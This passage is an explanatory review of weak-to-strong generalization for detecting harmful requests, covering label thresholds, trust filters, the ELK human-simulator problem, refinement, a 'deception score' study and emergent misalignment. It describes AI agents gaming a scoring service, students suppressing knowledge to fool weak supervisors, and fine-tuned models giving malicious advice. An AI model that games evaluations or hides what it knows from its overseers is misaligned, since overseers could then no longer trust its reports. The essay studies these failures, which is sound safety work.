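The threshold is a problem for harm detection. Burns and colleagues reset it for each batch of training examples so that exactly half of the batch counted as positive, rather than fixing it at 50%. This suited their datasets, in which they had balanced the two classes, but harmful requests are usually a minority. In the earlier example, 2,000 of 10,000 requests are harmful, so a threshold at the halfway point would treat 5,000 as harmful, including at least 3,000 harmless ones.

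For unbalanced data, a footnote recommends taking the share of positives from the weak labels, but a labeler with a blind spot undercounts harmful requests. The labeler in the example flags 1,885 requests: 1,615 evident harms, 30 expert-only harms and 240 harmless requests. Even if the student ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, only the top 1,885 count as harmful, and the other 115 harmful requests get pushed toward "permissible". These will probably be expert-only harms, because the weak labels have been lowering them in the student's ranking.

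That would still leave 185 of the 300 expert-only harms above the threshold, but only because of the labeler's 240 false alarms. Suppose a more careful labeler misses the same harms but never flags a harmless request, so it flags only 1,645 requests. If the student ranks the 1,700 evident harms first, they fill all 1,645 places above the threshold, and every expert-only harm falls below it.

An expert could estimate the true share of harmful requests from a random sample and use it to set the threshold. This takes a lot of expert time. With a sample of 400, the estimate could easily be off by four percentage points in either direction, which is more than the 1.15-point undercount in the first case. Burns and colleagues also report poor results with confidence losses on highly unbalanced data, so a better threshold might not be enough.

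### What later methods add

Most of the newer methods try to work out which weak labels to trust. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the labeler's internal activations whether its answer is right. They train the network on a dataset with correct answers, apply it to a different dataset of the same type, and then train the student only on the labels it predicts are most likely to be right.

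These are the average results on five sets of multiple-choice questions, with a labeler that gets 52.6% right and a much larger student, Qwen3-14B:

| Training of the student | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 79.4% |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% |
| Weak labels with the highest predicted accuracy | 87.1% |
| Correct labels | 87.0% |

This is about the strongest evidence that the student's knowledge corrects the labels. The labeler is wrong nearly half the time, yet training on a random sample of its labels still improves the student by more than six points. With filtered labels, the student does as well as it does with correct ones. Across eight pairs of labeler and student, filtered labels were statistically as good as correct ones in five, better in one and worse in two.

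But the student was far better than its labeler before any training. These figures imply that the untrained student would already have a PGR of 78%. A high PGR can therefore mean that the student needed little help. It doesn't show that training on weak labels would preserve the student's judgment where the labels are consistently wrong. A small model's errors on school-science questions probably follow no simple rule that a student could learn.

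The filter may also miss a blind spot. If the labeler has no knowledge of a compound, the labeler's activations may look the same as they do for an ordinary homework question, and the network would have nothing to detect. The network could learn to treat labels on specialist names as unreliable if its own training data included expert-only harms with correct labels, but an expert would have to supply those labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that the filter worked less well when the type of task changed.

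*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate whether the strong student already knows the answer, and uses the weak label only when it doesn't. In principle, this suits harms that only experts recognize, because the student would never train on the permissive label for a compound it recognizes. But the method depends on the classifier, which the paper cautions might not be fully robust.

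One of the methods that AI agents found for Wen and colleagues comes close to a procedure for making the student's knowledge override the labels. It has three steps and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.78.

1. Ask the untrained strong model for its opinion on each example, with several phrasings.
2. Estimate how error-prone the labeler is on different kinds of examples, partly from how often it disagrees with the strong model.
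3. Combine the two by Bayes' rule. Where the labeler seems unreliable, the new label follows the strong model's opinion. Train the student on the new labels, then repeat the process with the student's improved opinions.

This method gained only half a point with a production model. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the first step, where the production model's quick A-or-B preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that letting the model reason before it answers would have helped, but they didn't try it. That is plausible for dangerous science, since some models recognize many more hazards when they reason first.

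Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.75, could make a labeler's blind spot worse. It gives higher scores to examples whose neighbors in the strong model's internal representation have the same weak label, then discards the lower-scoring half of the data. Isolated mistakes get low scores because their neighbors have different labels. But if the labeler wrongly passes a whole cluster of similar requests, their labels all match, so the method would tend to treat those labels as especially reliable.

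The best score, 0.97, also needs a caveat, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring against the correct answers as often as they liked. Some exploited this, for instance by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. Nobody has such a scoring service for harms that only experts recognize. The top method worked on new math and coding datasets after some tuning, but a second method failed on code, where the student's unaided predictions were poor.

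### When a wrong label has correct neighbors

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers an explanation of when a student corrects its labeler. It distinguishes *pseudolabel correction*, in which the student gets items right that the labeler got wrong, from *coverage expansion*, in which the student gets items right that the labeler didn't label.

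Both effects depend on neighborhoods. Two requests are neighbors if they are close in the student's representation or, in the team's experiment, if one is a paraphrase of the other. A good student gives most neighbors the same answer. If a harmful request has the wrong label but many of its neighbors have the right one, a student that copies the mistake will tend to get the neighbors wrong too, which raises its training loss. Its loss is lower if it ignores the wrong label.

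To make this precise, take a class of items with the same true label, such as all harmful requests. Let *α* now stand for the share of the class with wrong labels, which must be under one half. The theory also needs a measure of how well the right labels surround the wrong ones, called *expansion* and written *c*. Any sufficiently large fraction of the correctly labeled items must have neighbors among at least *c* times that fraction of the wrongly labeled ones. If the student also gives the same answer throughout every neighborhood, and doesn't stray too far from the weak labels, then

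student's true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

With no expansion, the last term is α, and the bound is never better than the labeler's own error rate. The larger *c* is, the more correction the theory guarantees. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give the same answer to most neighbors rather than all of them, which is more realistic for a language model.

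An experiment tested the theory on movie reviews with a deliberately crude labeler. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation of the text.

| | Expansion (c) | Labeler's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
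| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative reviews | 0.848 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.497 | 33% | 35% |

The same student, trained on the same labels, corrected most of the mistakes in one class and none, on balance, in the other. The theory predicted this from the expansion figures. On reviews the labeler had skipped, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, so coverage expansion occurred in both classes.

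Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur reach a compatible result by a different method in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For squared error, they prove that the student improves on its labeler by at least as much as it disagrees with the weak labels after training. The proof assumes that training selects the student from a convex set of functions, as when it adjusts only a model's last layer, and that one of those functions gives the correct answers.

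The last condition is essential. Li and Cai drop it and construct two situations that look identical to anyone without correct labels. Training on one labeler's labels reduces the squared error by 3 in the first situation and increases it by 1 in the second. Disagreement between student and labeler therefore doesn't prove that the student is right, and finding out requires at least a few correct labels.

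### Two expert-only harms

The neighborhood theory makes opposite predictions for different expert-only harms. Suppose there are 100 harmful requests about one restricted material. In 85, the user calls the material by its common name, which the labeler recognizes, so it flags those requests. The other 15 use an obscure trade name, and the labeler marks them harmless. The student has learned that both names refer to the same material, so its representations of all 100 requests are close together.

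Suppose 100 chatbot replies gently steer lonely users away from their friends. The labeler flags ten that seem a little odd and passes the other 90. The neighbors of those 90 are mostly other warm, manipulative replies that the labeler also passed, along with some genuinely kind advice that it was right to pass.

The table gives the number of times each rule would contradict the training labels:

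| What the student learns | Restricted material | Manipulative replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark all 100 as harmful | 15 | 90 |
| Mark all 100 as permissible | 85 | 10 |
| Copy every label | 0 | 0 |

A student that treats neighboring cases alike has to choose between the first two rows. For the restricted material, it fits the labels best by marking everything as harmful, which corrects the labeler's 15 mistakes. For the manipulative replies, it fits them best by marking everything as permissible, so it misses even the ten cases that the labeler caught and does worse than the labeler.

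Copying every label fits the data perfectly in both cases, but it requires the student to treat the trade name as an exception. Whether the student does so depends on how easily it can learn the labeler's errors, which researchers have tested directly in experiments on error structure.

An optimist could reply that a strong enough student might group the manipulative replies with openly controlling messages, such as "stop seeing your friends or I'll leave you", rather than in a separate cluster, if its representation captures what the replies do to people. The labeler does flag the openly controlling messages, so the student would have correctly labeled neighbors to learn from. This is a serious reply, because a text's neighbors depend on the student, and better models may well group texts by their effects more than by their tone. But the 90 wrong labels remain in the training data, and the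 student would need enough correctly labeled neighbors to outweigh them.

Lang and colleagues' guarantee can hold for a whole class even when the student fails on part of it. In the example with 10,000 requests, the labeler misses 355 of the 2,000 harmful ones, or 17.75%. Suppose the correctly labeled harms have neighbors among the 85 evident harms that the labeler missed, but none among the 270 expert-only ones. Expansion is then at most 85/355, or about 0.24. A student that corrects all 85 labels and copies the other 270 disagrees with the labeler on 4.25% of the harmful requests, which bounds its error at about 15.6%. This guarantees an improvement on the labeler's 17.75%, even though the student has corrected no mistakes in the expert-only slice. Lang and colleagues allow a class to be divided into smaller parts, but if the slice is its own part, the guarantee no longer applies because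 90% of the slice's labels are wrong.

### When to stop training

Correction can also fade as training goes on. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much stronger than the labeler, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by 15 points on the language tasks, but finding that moment required correct labels. Stopping at the right time mattered less with the confidence loss.

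*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows a similar pattern mathematically for a small neural network that learns from a simpler one. When data is plentiful, the student corrects labels early in training, and further training can then undo some of the benefit. A developer who wants the student's knowledge to override the labels has a reason to train briefly. But the developer can't use agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop, because that agreement rises when the student starts to copy the labeler's mistakes.

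### Training only on harms the labeler can judge

If wrong labels cause the problem, a developer could avoid them by having the labeler judge only requests it understands and skip any that contain an unfamiliar name. The student would learn the concept of harm from the obvious cases and apply it to the skipped requests. Lang and colleagues call this coverage expansion. Burns and colleagues study a similar idea, *easy-to-hard generalization*, in which the student trains on easy examples with correct labels and is then tested on hard ones.

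Chess puzzles suit this test because each has a difficulty rating based on how often people solve it. Burns and colleagues trained models only on puzzles below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 (very easy) to 1300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

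The results on language tasks were better. Large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the full test set, although adding harder examples usually helped. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 ranked the questions by difficulty, and students trained on the easiest ones generalized very well to the hard ones. But some of the "hard" questions may not have been hard, because GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder even when the extra context made them easier for small models.

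The chess result may understate how well a student would recognize restricted compounds. Solving a hard puzzle means calculating many moves ahead, and easy puzzles give little practice at that. Recognizing a compound by its trade name mostly means recalling knowledge that the student either has or lacks before training starts. The chess models also lost little of their original ability on hard puzzles, which is somewhat reassuring. If a student could already recognize an expert-only harm, keeping that ability through training would be much better than learning to call the harm permissible.

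It is hard to get the labeler to skip the right requests. A layperson who meets an unfamiliar chemical name may realize they can't judge the request, and a labeling guide could tell them to pass such requests to someone else. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler version, keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class that the labeler was most confident about. This helped when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Confidence may not help at all with manipulative text, because a labeler who finds a reply kind and helpful has no reason to feel unsure about it.

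## The case that the student learns the labeler's mistakes

The chemist on the moderation team used her own knowledge because she wanted to stop dangerous requests. Suppose her employer instead pays her for each decision that matches what her colleagues would have decided. She soon notices that they allow nearly every request with an unfamiliar chemical name, so she does the same. She still knows the chemistry, but she would earn less if she used it.

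The training loss measures how well the student predicts the weak labels, whether those labels are right or wrong. If the labeler's mistakes follow a pattern, a student that reproduces the pattern has a lower loss than one that corrects it, so training gives the student an incentive to copy the mistakes. Even optimists expect the student to imitate the labeler completely with unlimited data, so the disagreement is about how close real training comes to that.

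### What an override costs

In the example with 10,000 requests, the labeler marks 90% of the expert-only slice as permissible. If the student gives each item in the slice a probability *q* of being harmful, its average cross-entropy on those items is

loss = −0.1 · ln(q) − 0.9 · ln(1 − q)

The loss is measured in *nats*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. It is lowest when *q* is 10%, which is how often the labeler flags such items.

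| Student's probability of "harmful" | Student's answer | Loss per slice item | Extra loss, averaged over all requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | Harmful | 2.70 | 0.07 |
| 70% | Harmful | 1.12 | 0.02 |
| 51% | Harmful | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 10% | Permissible | 0.33 | 0 |

Within the slice, confidently overriding the labeler produces about eight times as much loss as imitating the labeler. But the slice is only 3% of the data, so overriding adds just 0.07 nats to the average loss across all the data.

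How much 0.07 matters depends on how far training has progressed. A student that gives every request a 50% chance of being harmful has an average loss of 0.69. If it then learns the general concept of harm and how often the labeler makes mistakes on ordinary requests, but keeps its 95% estimates in the slice, its loss falls to about 0.22. Learning to make an exception for specialist names would lower the loss to about 0.15. To reduce it further, the student would have to predict the labeler's mistakes on ordinary requests too.

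Most of the improvement therefore comes from learning what harm is, and a short training run may end before the student learns the exception. Regularization, which penalizes the student for moving far from the original model, can also preserve the override if learning the exception would add more than 0.07 to the penalty. But in long, unregularized training, learning the exception becomes the largest improvement still available, so the override should eventually disappear. How soon depends on how easily the student can learn the labeler's mistakes, which has to be tested experimentally.

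Training could also remove nearly all of the student's confidence without changing its answer, because overriding the labeler with 51% confidence incurs only a sixth of the penalty incurred at 95%. A developer who checks only the yes-or-no answers would see no change, although a little more training could reverse the student's answer.

The small average also hides how quickly evidence for the exception builds up. A statistician who starts out favoring the confident override over the 10% estimate by a million to one would need, on average, only six slice items to change their mind, and the dataset has 300. Fine-tuning doesn't weigh hypotheses this way, but the calculation shows that the labels contain more than enough information to teach the mistake.

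### More labels, more copying

Mathematical results for simpler learners support the idea that more labels eventually lead the student to copy more of the labeler's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a teacher and a student that are linear models of the same size. The teacher learns from a limited number of noisy examples and labels *m* new inputs, and the student trains until it fits those labels perfectly. The student can still outperform the teacher, but only if *m* is in an intermediate range, because it learns too little from too few labels and can reproduce the teacher's errors when given too many.

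Zeinalpour and Najafi also study students with more features than their teachers. They find that extra labels help such a student when the number of features limits what it can learn, but too many labels again destroy its advantage when the number of labels is the limit. They cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually drove the student's advantage toward zero, even with a large gap in capacity.

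In this theory, the teacher's errors come from noise and scarce data, but a labeler that doesn't recognize specialist names makes consistent errors. The theory therefore can't predict how many labels it would take to remove an override of expert-only harms.

### Two reporters

An older version of the argument concerns a model that has to report what it knows. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what a security camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe when it is gone. To forecast the misleading picture, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

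The developers then train another part, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They use answers from people who have watched the video. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce:

- The *direct translator* uses the predictor's knowledge to report where the diamond is.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that.

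If people label only situations they fully understand, both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. But if people make a systematic mistake, the human simulator can copy it and get a lower loss than the other reporter.

The direct translator would report whether a request is dangerous, while the human simulator would report whether the labeler would think so. They would agree about an openly violent request but disagree about one that refers to a restricted compound by a trade name the labeler doesn't recognize. In weak-to-strong training, a student that acts as the direct translator overrides the label, while one that acts as the human simulator suppresses the student's knowledge.

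Training only on harms that the labeler can judge solves only part of the problem. Leaving out the specialist requests removes the wrong labels, so the human simulator loses its advantage, but both reporters fit the remaining data equally well. Which one the student learns then depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of training to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

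Christiano and colleagues mostly set labeling errors aside because they consider them easier to fix than an inductive bias toward the human simulator. As a rough guide, they suggest that if the direct translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, the error rate should be well below 1 in 10,000. The labeler in the running example makes 270 mistakes in the slice alone, nearly all from one blind spot.

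Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. Their argument therefore shows that training *could* produce a human simulator, but not how likely this is.

It is also hard to design training that reliably favors the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. This should count against a human simulator, whose answers don't depend on anything a person can't see. But the simulator could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers a person might find plausible. In the same way, a student could let specialist names affect its answers without using what it has learned about the compounds.

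For practical use, Christiano and colleagues suggest training a variety of reporters and treating an action as suspicious if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm no human would have raised is probably not simulating a human. A developer could likewise train several students and review every request that any of them flags. This fails if training rewards any of the students for raising alarms, and a student that flags every unfamiliar chemical name would fill the review queue with harmless requests, such as homework questions.

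### When both the labeler and the student are biased

Somerstep and colleagues offer a more formal version of the argument. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat the untrained strong model as a mixture of concepts. Asked whether a request is harmful, for instance, it might draw partly on "dangerous", partly on "illegal" and partly on "offensive". The labeler uses the right concept but applies it badly. Fine-tuning fits the weak labels while a penalty of strength *η* pulls the student toward its original state. On average, this gives

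trained student = 1/(1 + η) · labeler + η/(1 + η) · untrained student

The trained student's estimate thus falls between the labeler's and the untrained student's. If the labeler gives a specialist request a 10% chance of being harmful and the untrained student gives it 95%, then with *η* = 1 the trained student gives it 52.5%, just enough to override the labeler. With *η* = 0.5, it gives 38% and lets the request through.

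If *b*₁ is the labeler's bias and *b*₂ the untrained student's, the trained student's expected squared error is at least

[1/(1 + η)]² · b₁² + [η/(1 + η)]² · b₂²

Without the penalty, the student inherits all of the labeler's bias, and with a very large penalty it learns nothing from the labels. Any penalty in between leaves some of each bias, so no setting removes both.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Each concept is a linear function of the input, the concepts don't overlap, and the strong model already has the right one. There is only one labeler, and its answers are numbers on a continuous scale. Somerstep and colleagues point out that using a continuous scale rules out the clearly separated classes that often help students improve on their labels. "Harmful" and "permissible" may be separate enough to help, so the result could be too pessimistic for harm judgments. If the labeler's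 errors are random instead of biased, a student trained without the penalty can average them out.

### Pirates with bad facts

Somerstep and colleagues tested the theory by having small models teach larger ones to talk like pirates. This task let them score the lesson (pirate style) separately from the labeler's mistakes (wrong facts). One small model, Falcon-7B, answered a film question in good pirate style but credited John Wayne with a role that Paul Newman played.

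Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini on such answers substantially reduced their accuracy, and the drop was larger when the labeler was less accurate. When asked for rhymes for "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 listed several, while the fine-tuned version said in pirate dialect that it would provide some but gave none.

On math problems, GPT-3.5 often did worse after training on weak labels than before. Somerstep and colleagues argue that a result should count as weak-to-strong generalization only if the student does better than it did before this training, whereas Burns and colleagues compare the student with its labeler. Comparing the student with its earlier performance is a useful extra check for expert-only harms, because a student could recognize these harms better than its labeler does and still have lost most of its original ability to recognize them.

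The alternative that Somerstep and colleagues propose is *refinement*, which replaces the weak labels before training:

1. Put several of the labeler's examples into a prompt for the untrained strong model, followed by a new question.
2. Have the strong model answer the question in the manner of the examples.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on these new answers instead of the labeler's.

GPT-3.5 picked up the pirate style from the examples and correctly named Paul Newman. The next table compares refinement with two methods based on ideas from Burns and colleagues. In *bootstrapping*, the labeler trains GPT-3.5, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. The other method, a stand-in for the confidence loss, pairs each weak answer with one from the strong model. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's scores on a test of truthfulness, on a scale of 1 to 10, averaged over four labelers.

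| Method | Accuracy | Pirate style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Weak answers plus the student's own | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Bootstrapping taught the student the style along with the labeler's mistakes. Mixing in the student's own answers kept the student mostly accurate but halved its style score, as the formula predicts when training keeps the student closer to the original model. Refinement did well on both style and accuracy, though it improved GPT-4o-mini only a little on math problems.

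### Why refinement may fail on expert-only harms

Refinement works if the strong model can infer the right concept from flawed examples. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in their setting, the chance of inferring the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt. Their result requires that the labeler's answers don't resemble any other concept the strong model has.

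The pirate task meets this condition, because no rival concept explains a mixture of pirate talk and wrong film trivia. But a model trained on internet text probably has a concept of "sounds dangerous to a layperson" as well as "dangerous", and a layperson's labels fit the first better. If the prompt includes specialist requests with permissive labels, a strong model that is good at inferring concepts should infer the wrong one. If it includes only ordinary requests, both concepts fit, and the outcome depends on which one the model already favored. Refinement therefore doesn't avoid the problem of the two reporters. Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in an appendix and add an assumption that excludes labelers whose answers match one of the strong model's other concepts.

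A follow-up paper, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), gives less reason for optimism about refinement in general. It assumes that the strong model has incomplete information about how the labeler errs. The model may then mistake one concept for another, and some error remains no matter how much data there is, with refinement as well as with ordinary training on weak labels.

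The follow-up also describes an idealized procedure that converges to the right answer. It uses the weak labels only to find out which concept the labeler has in mind, and takes the answers from the strong model. In a small experiment, this taught the pirate style without reducing accuracy, but the procedure may not be practical for real tasks. It also requires the labeler's version of a concept to be closer to the strong model's version of it than to any other concept, which is doubtful when laypeople judge specialist harms.

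### Are students good at copying?

The main reply is that real students imitate their labelers poorly. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copy fewer mistakes, and they cite earlier research in which models had surprising difficulty matching other models' predictions, even with enough capacity to do so. A small model's mistakes may come from odd associations that the student doesn't share and that would be hard to learn from limited data. If so, ordinary fine-tuning never gets close to the loss-minimizing student.

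Burns and colleagues worry, however, that people may be easier to imitate than small models, a problem they call imitation saliency. If the labels come from people, the student may already be good at predicting the labeler's judgments before training starts. It would then only have to learn to give those predictions as its answers, and a few hundred slice items might be enough for that.

This worry seems especially serious for harms that only experts recognize, because the layperson's mistake is easy to describe. To reproduce it, the student only has to judge whether someone without specialist training would recognize the danger. Anyone who explains a technical term to general readers makes a similar judgment, and pretraining data contain many examples. Jiang and colleagues relied on a model's ability to make this kind of judgment when they had GPT-4o-mini disguise the *SoSBench* requests.

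Christiano and colleagues also expect that a reporter could reuse the predictor's model of humans. They don't consider this central to the problem, since a reporter without access to that model could still learn to simulate people.

Paid labelers may be harder to imitate than a typical layperson. They follow written guidelines, work quickly and disagree with one another, so some of their mistakes won't match anything the student learned from ordinary text. Burns and colleagues suggest testing how much the source of the labels matters by having third graders supervise the strongest current models.

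Replacing the people with a small model may not remove the danger either. A small model might pass a request because, like a layperson, it doesn't recognize the compound's trade name. A student that is bad at copying a small model's other mistakes could still learn this one easily.

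## The case that wrong labels cause wider misbehavior

Every week, the chemist who earns more by agreeing with her colleagues approves requests that she knows could get people hurt. She may conclude that nobody on the team cares much about safety, and become careless about medical and financial questions too. A coworker who knows no chemistry would approve the same requests without drawing that conclusion, because they look like homework to him.

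If language models learn similarly, a permissive label does more damage to a student that recognizes the harm than to one that doesn't. The student's knowledge, which optimists rely on to correct the labels, would then make the wrong labels more harmful.

### Failures that the labeler can't see

Yang and colleagues worry about a student that behaves well on the harms its labeler understands and badly on the others. They study what happens when harmlessness competes with a second goal, as it does with helpfulness in most chatbots. The second goal makes the student get some items wrong that it would otherwise have got right. They call these losses the *conflict tax* and want to know which items are affected.

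They sort the test items by whether the labeler, the student, both or neither know the answer, and then calculate a *deception score*:

deception score = (losses on items that only the student knows) / (all losses due to the second goal)

If the second goal makes the student lose 200 correct answers, and 80 of those are on items that the student knows and the labeler doesn't, the score is 0.4. Yang and colleagues argue that a student should give up items of this kind last.

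Their data come from CAI-Harmless, a collection of prompts that each have two answers, and the models have to pick the more harmless one. The team used 4,000 pairs with correct labels, 4,000 with weak labels and 4,000 for testing. The first experiments used GPT-2 models and two slightly newer OPT models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. Later ones added Mistral-7B and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion.

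The second goal took two forms. In the *explicit conflict*, training rewarded the student for favoring the harmful answer whenever the student already leaned toward it. In the more realistic *implicit conflict*, the student also trained on 4,000 pairs with correct labels for helpfulness.

In the first experiments, every deception score was around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5, especially with the smallest GPT-2 model as the labeler. Scores rose with the student's ability and fell with the labeler's. The pattern was similar when the student learned only which answer the labeler preferred, not how confident the labeler was. Each result comes from a single training run.

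Yang and colleagues then tried to lower the scores. Keeping only correct labels that the labeler gave with at least 75% confidence made no real difference. This is discouraging for the idea of having labelers skip any request they don't understand, because a competing goal can still damage the student's judgment on the skipped items even without wrong labels. Giving less weight to uncertain labels also did little. Bootstrapping with an intermediate model worked better and consistently lowered Mistral-7B's scores, but they stayed well above zero.

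### Is it deception?

The word "deception" suggests that the student works out what its labeler can't check and takes advantage of it. But the training loss in the explicit conflict could produce much of the same pattern without any strategy. Let *s* be the student's probability that the harmless answer is the better one, and *w* the labeler's. The loss is

L = CE(s, w) + 0.5 · CE(s, 0) if s is below 0.5

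L = CE(s, w) otherwise

While the student's probability *s* for the harmless answer is below 50%, the loss pulls *s* toward *w*/1.5, where *w* is the labeler's probability for that answer. If *w* is 60%, a student that starts below 50% settles at 40% and keeps giving the wrong answer. If *w* is 90%, the loss pulls the student toward 60%. Once the student passes 50%, the extra term disappears and the student continues to 90%.

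The boundary between the two cases is *w* = 75%, which is also the confidence at which Yang and colleagues count an item as known to the labeler. So on the training data, this loss can trap the student only on items the labeler doesn't know.

A more capable student knows more of those items, so more of its losses count as deception. Yang and colleagues reply that the score grew faster than the share of items that only the student knows. But the score can grow faster even if the student has no strategy. Suppose the labeler doesn't know 40% of the items and the losses fall evenly among them. If the share that only the student knows grows from 10% to 20% of all items, the deception score rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

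The implicit conflict has no such trap, so it needs another explanation. Weak labels carry the least information about items the labeler doesn't understand. The student may end up close to 50% on them, where a small push from another goal is enough to change its answer. This seems to have happened in an example from Yang and colleagues, where a user asks how to steal electricity. The labeler is a GPT-2 model and the student is Mistral-7B.

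| Mistral-7B's training | Probability it gives the harmless answer |
| --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 0.99 |
| GPT-2's labels | 0.53 |
| GPT-2's labels and helpfulness data | 0.30 |

The weak labels alone caused two-thirds of the drop. The helpfulness data only had to push the student past the threshold for failure, yet the deception score counts the whole failure as an effect of the second goal. The labeler in this example also knew very little. Any adult would recognize the harm in stealing electricity, so recognizing it takes expertise only by GPT-2's standard, not a human labeler's.

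Other researchers describe the result less dramatically. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) attributes it to strong models overfitting to noisy labels. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) distinguishes cases where the student is confidently wrong but the labeler is unsure from cases where the student may have inherited the labeler's confident mistake. A student trained by a labeler that confidently passes requests with unfamiliar names would inherit its mistakes, and could repeat them without intending to deceive.

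Yang and colleagues also looked for deception without a second goal, by comparing students trained on weak labels with the strong ceiling. Again the students failed on items that the labeler didn't know but they should have, and they failed more when the gap in ability was large. Yang and colleagues concede that this result is ambiguous, because a stronger student knows more of the items that the labeler gets wrong, so wrong labels affect more of its knowledge. They could not separate this effect from a greater tendency to deceive. The comparison is therefore evidence that wrong labels suppress knowledge, but not that the students suppress it strategically.

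In practice, a student may learn to give harmful answers even without a strategy. Developers nearly always train chatbots to be helpful as well as harmless, and a detailed answer to a specialist question looks helpful. If permissive labels don't teach the student whether to refuse questions about a restricted compound, training for helpfulness may lead it to answer them.

### From bad answers to bad behavior

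In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad misbehavior that develops from training on a narrow kind of bad answer.

Their controls matter for permissive labels. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that secure code did not have this effect, and neither did insecure code with an educational framing. That framing gave the insecure code a legitimate purpose, so the apparent intent behind an answer seems to affect what a model learns from it.

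Turner and colleagues got stronger effects from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. Models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, Turner's team saw the effect from insecure code only in versions specialized for coding. The other versions may have been worse at recognizing the security flaws, but the result doesn't establish that.

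In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared obvious with subtle errors. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and then write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested each resulting model with 44 prompts that might elicit misbehavior.

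Training on correct answers caused no misalignment, but training on either subtly or obviously wrong answers did. One model, trained on bad car advice, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones, so a harm doesn't have to be conspicuous to cause misalignment. But GPT-4o had written both kinds of errors, so it could probably recognize both. The comparison doesn't show what happens when a model lacks the knowledge to recognize the errors.

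Wang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. They split its internal activity into many features and found one, which they call the "toxic persona", that is most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that bad advice makes one of the unpleasant ones more prominent, including its other habits.

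### Training a model to contradict what it believes

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, test the role of knowledge more directly. They trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports. They divided the answers into five levels, from slightly wrong to absurd, and measured how strongly the original model disbelieved the answers at each level.

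The more the model disbelieved the answers it was trained on, the more misaligned it became. In math, its rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with mildly wrong solutions to over 60% with the most wrong ones. After training, the model gave wrong answers in its own words but still assigned higher probabilities to the right ones on multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect that this inconsistency causes the misalignment.

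In a more realistic experiment, they changed a single fact about a recent event at a time. They used 12 facts, each with two sets of training answers that asserted the same falsehood:

- For the *instructed* set, the model that wrote the answers had instructions to state the falsehood and never admit that it was false.
- For the *immersive* set, the model had a description of a world in which the falsehood was true.

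The team removed these instructions before training. The immersive answers caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. With the instructed answers, misalignment was higher when the model still represented the true fact more strongly internally (correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of test questions).

This suggests that suppression could have two outcomes. If a student learns from the permissive labels that a restricted compound is safe, it will pass dangerous requests but may otherwise behave normally. If it still represents the compound as dangerous but learns to answer "permissible" anyway, it could also become less trustworthy elsewhere.

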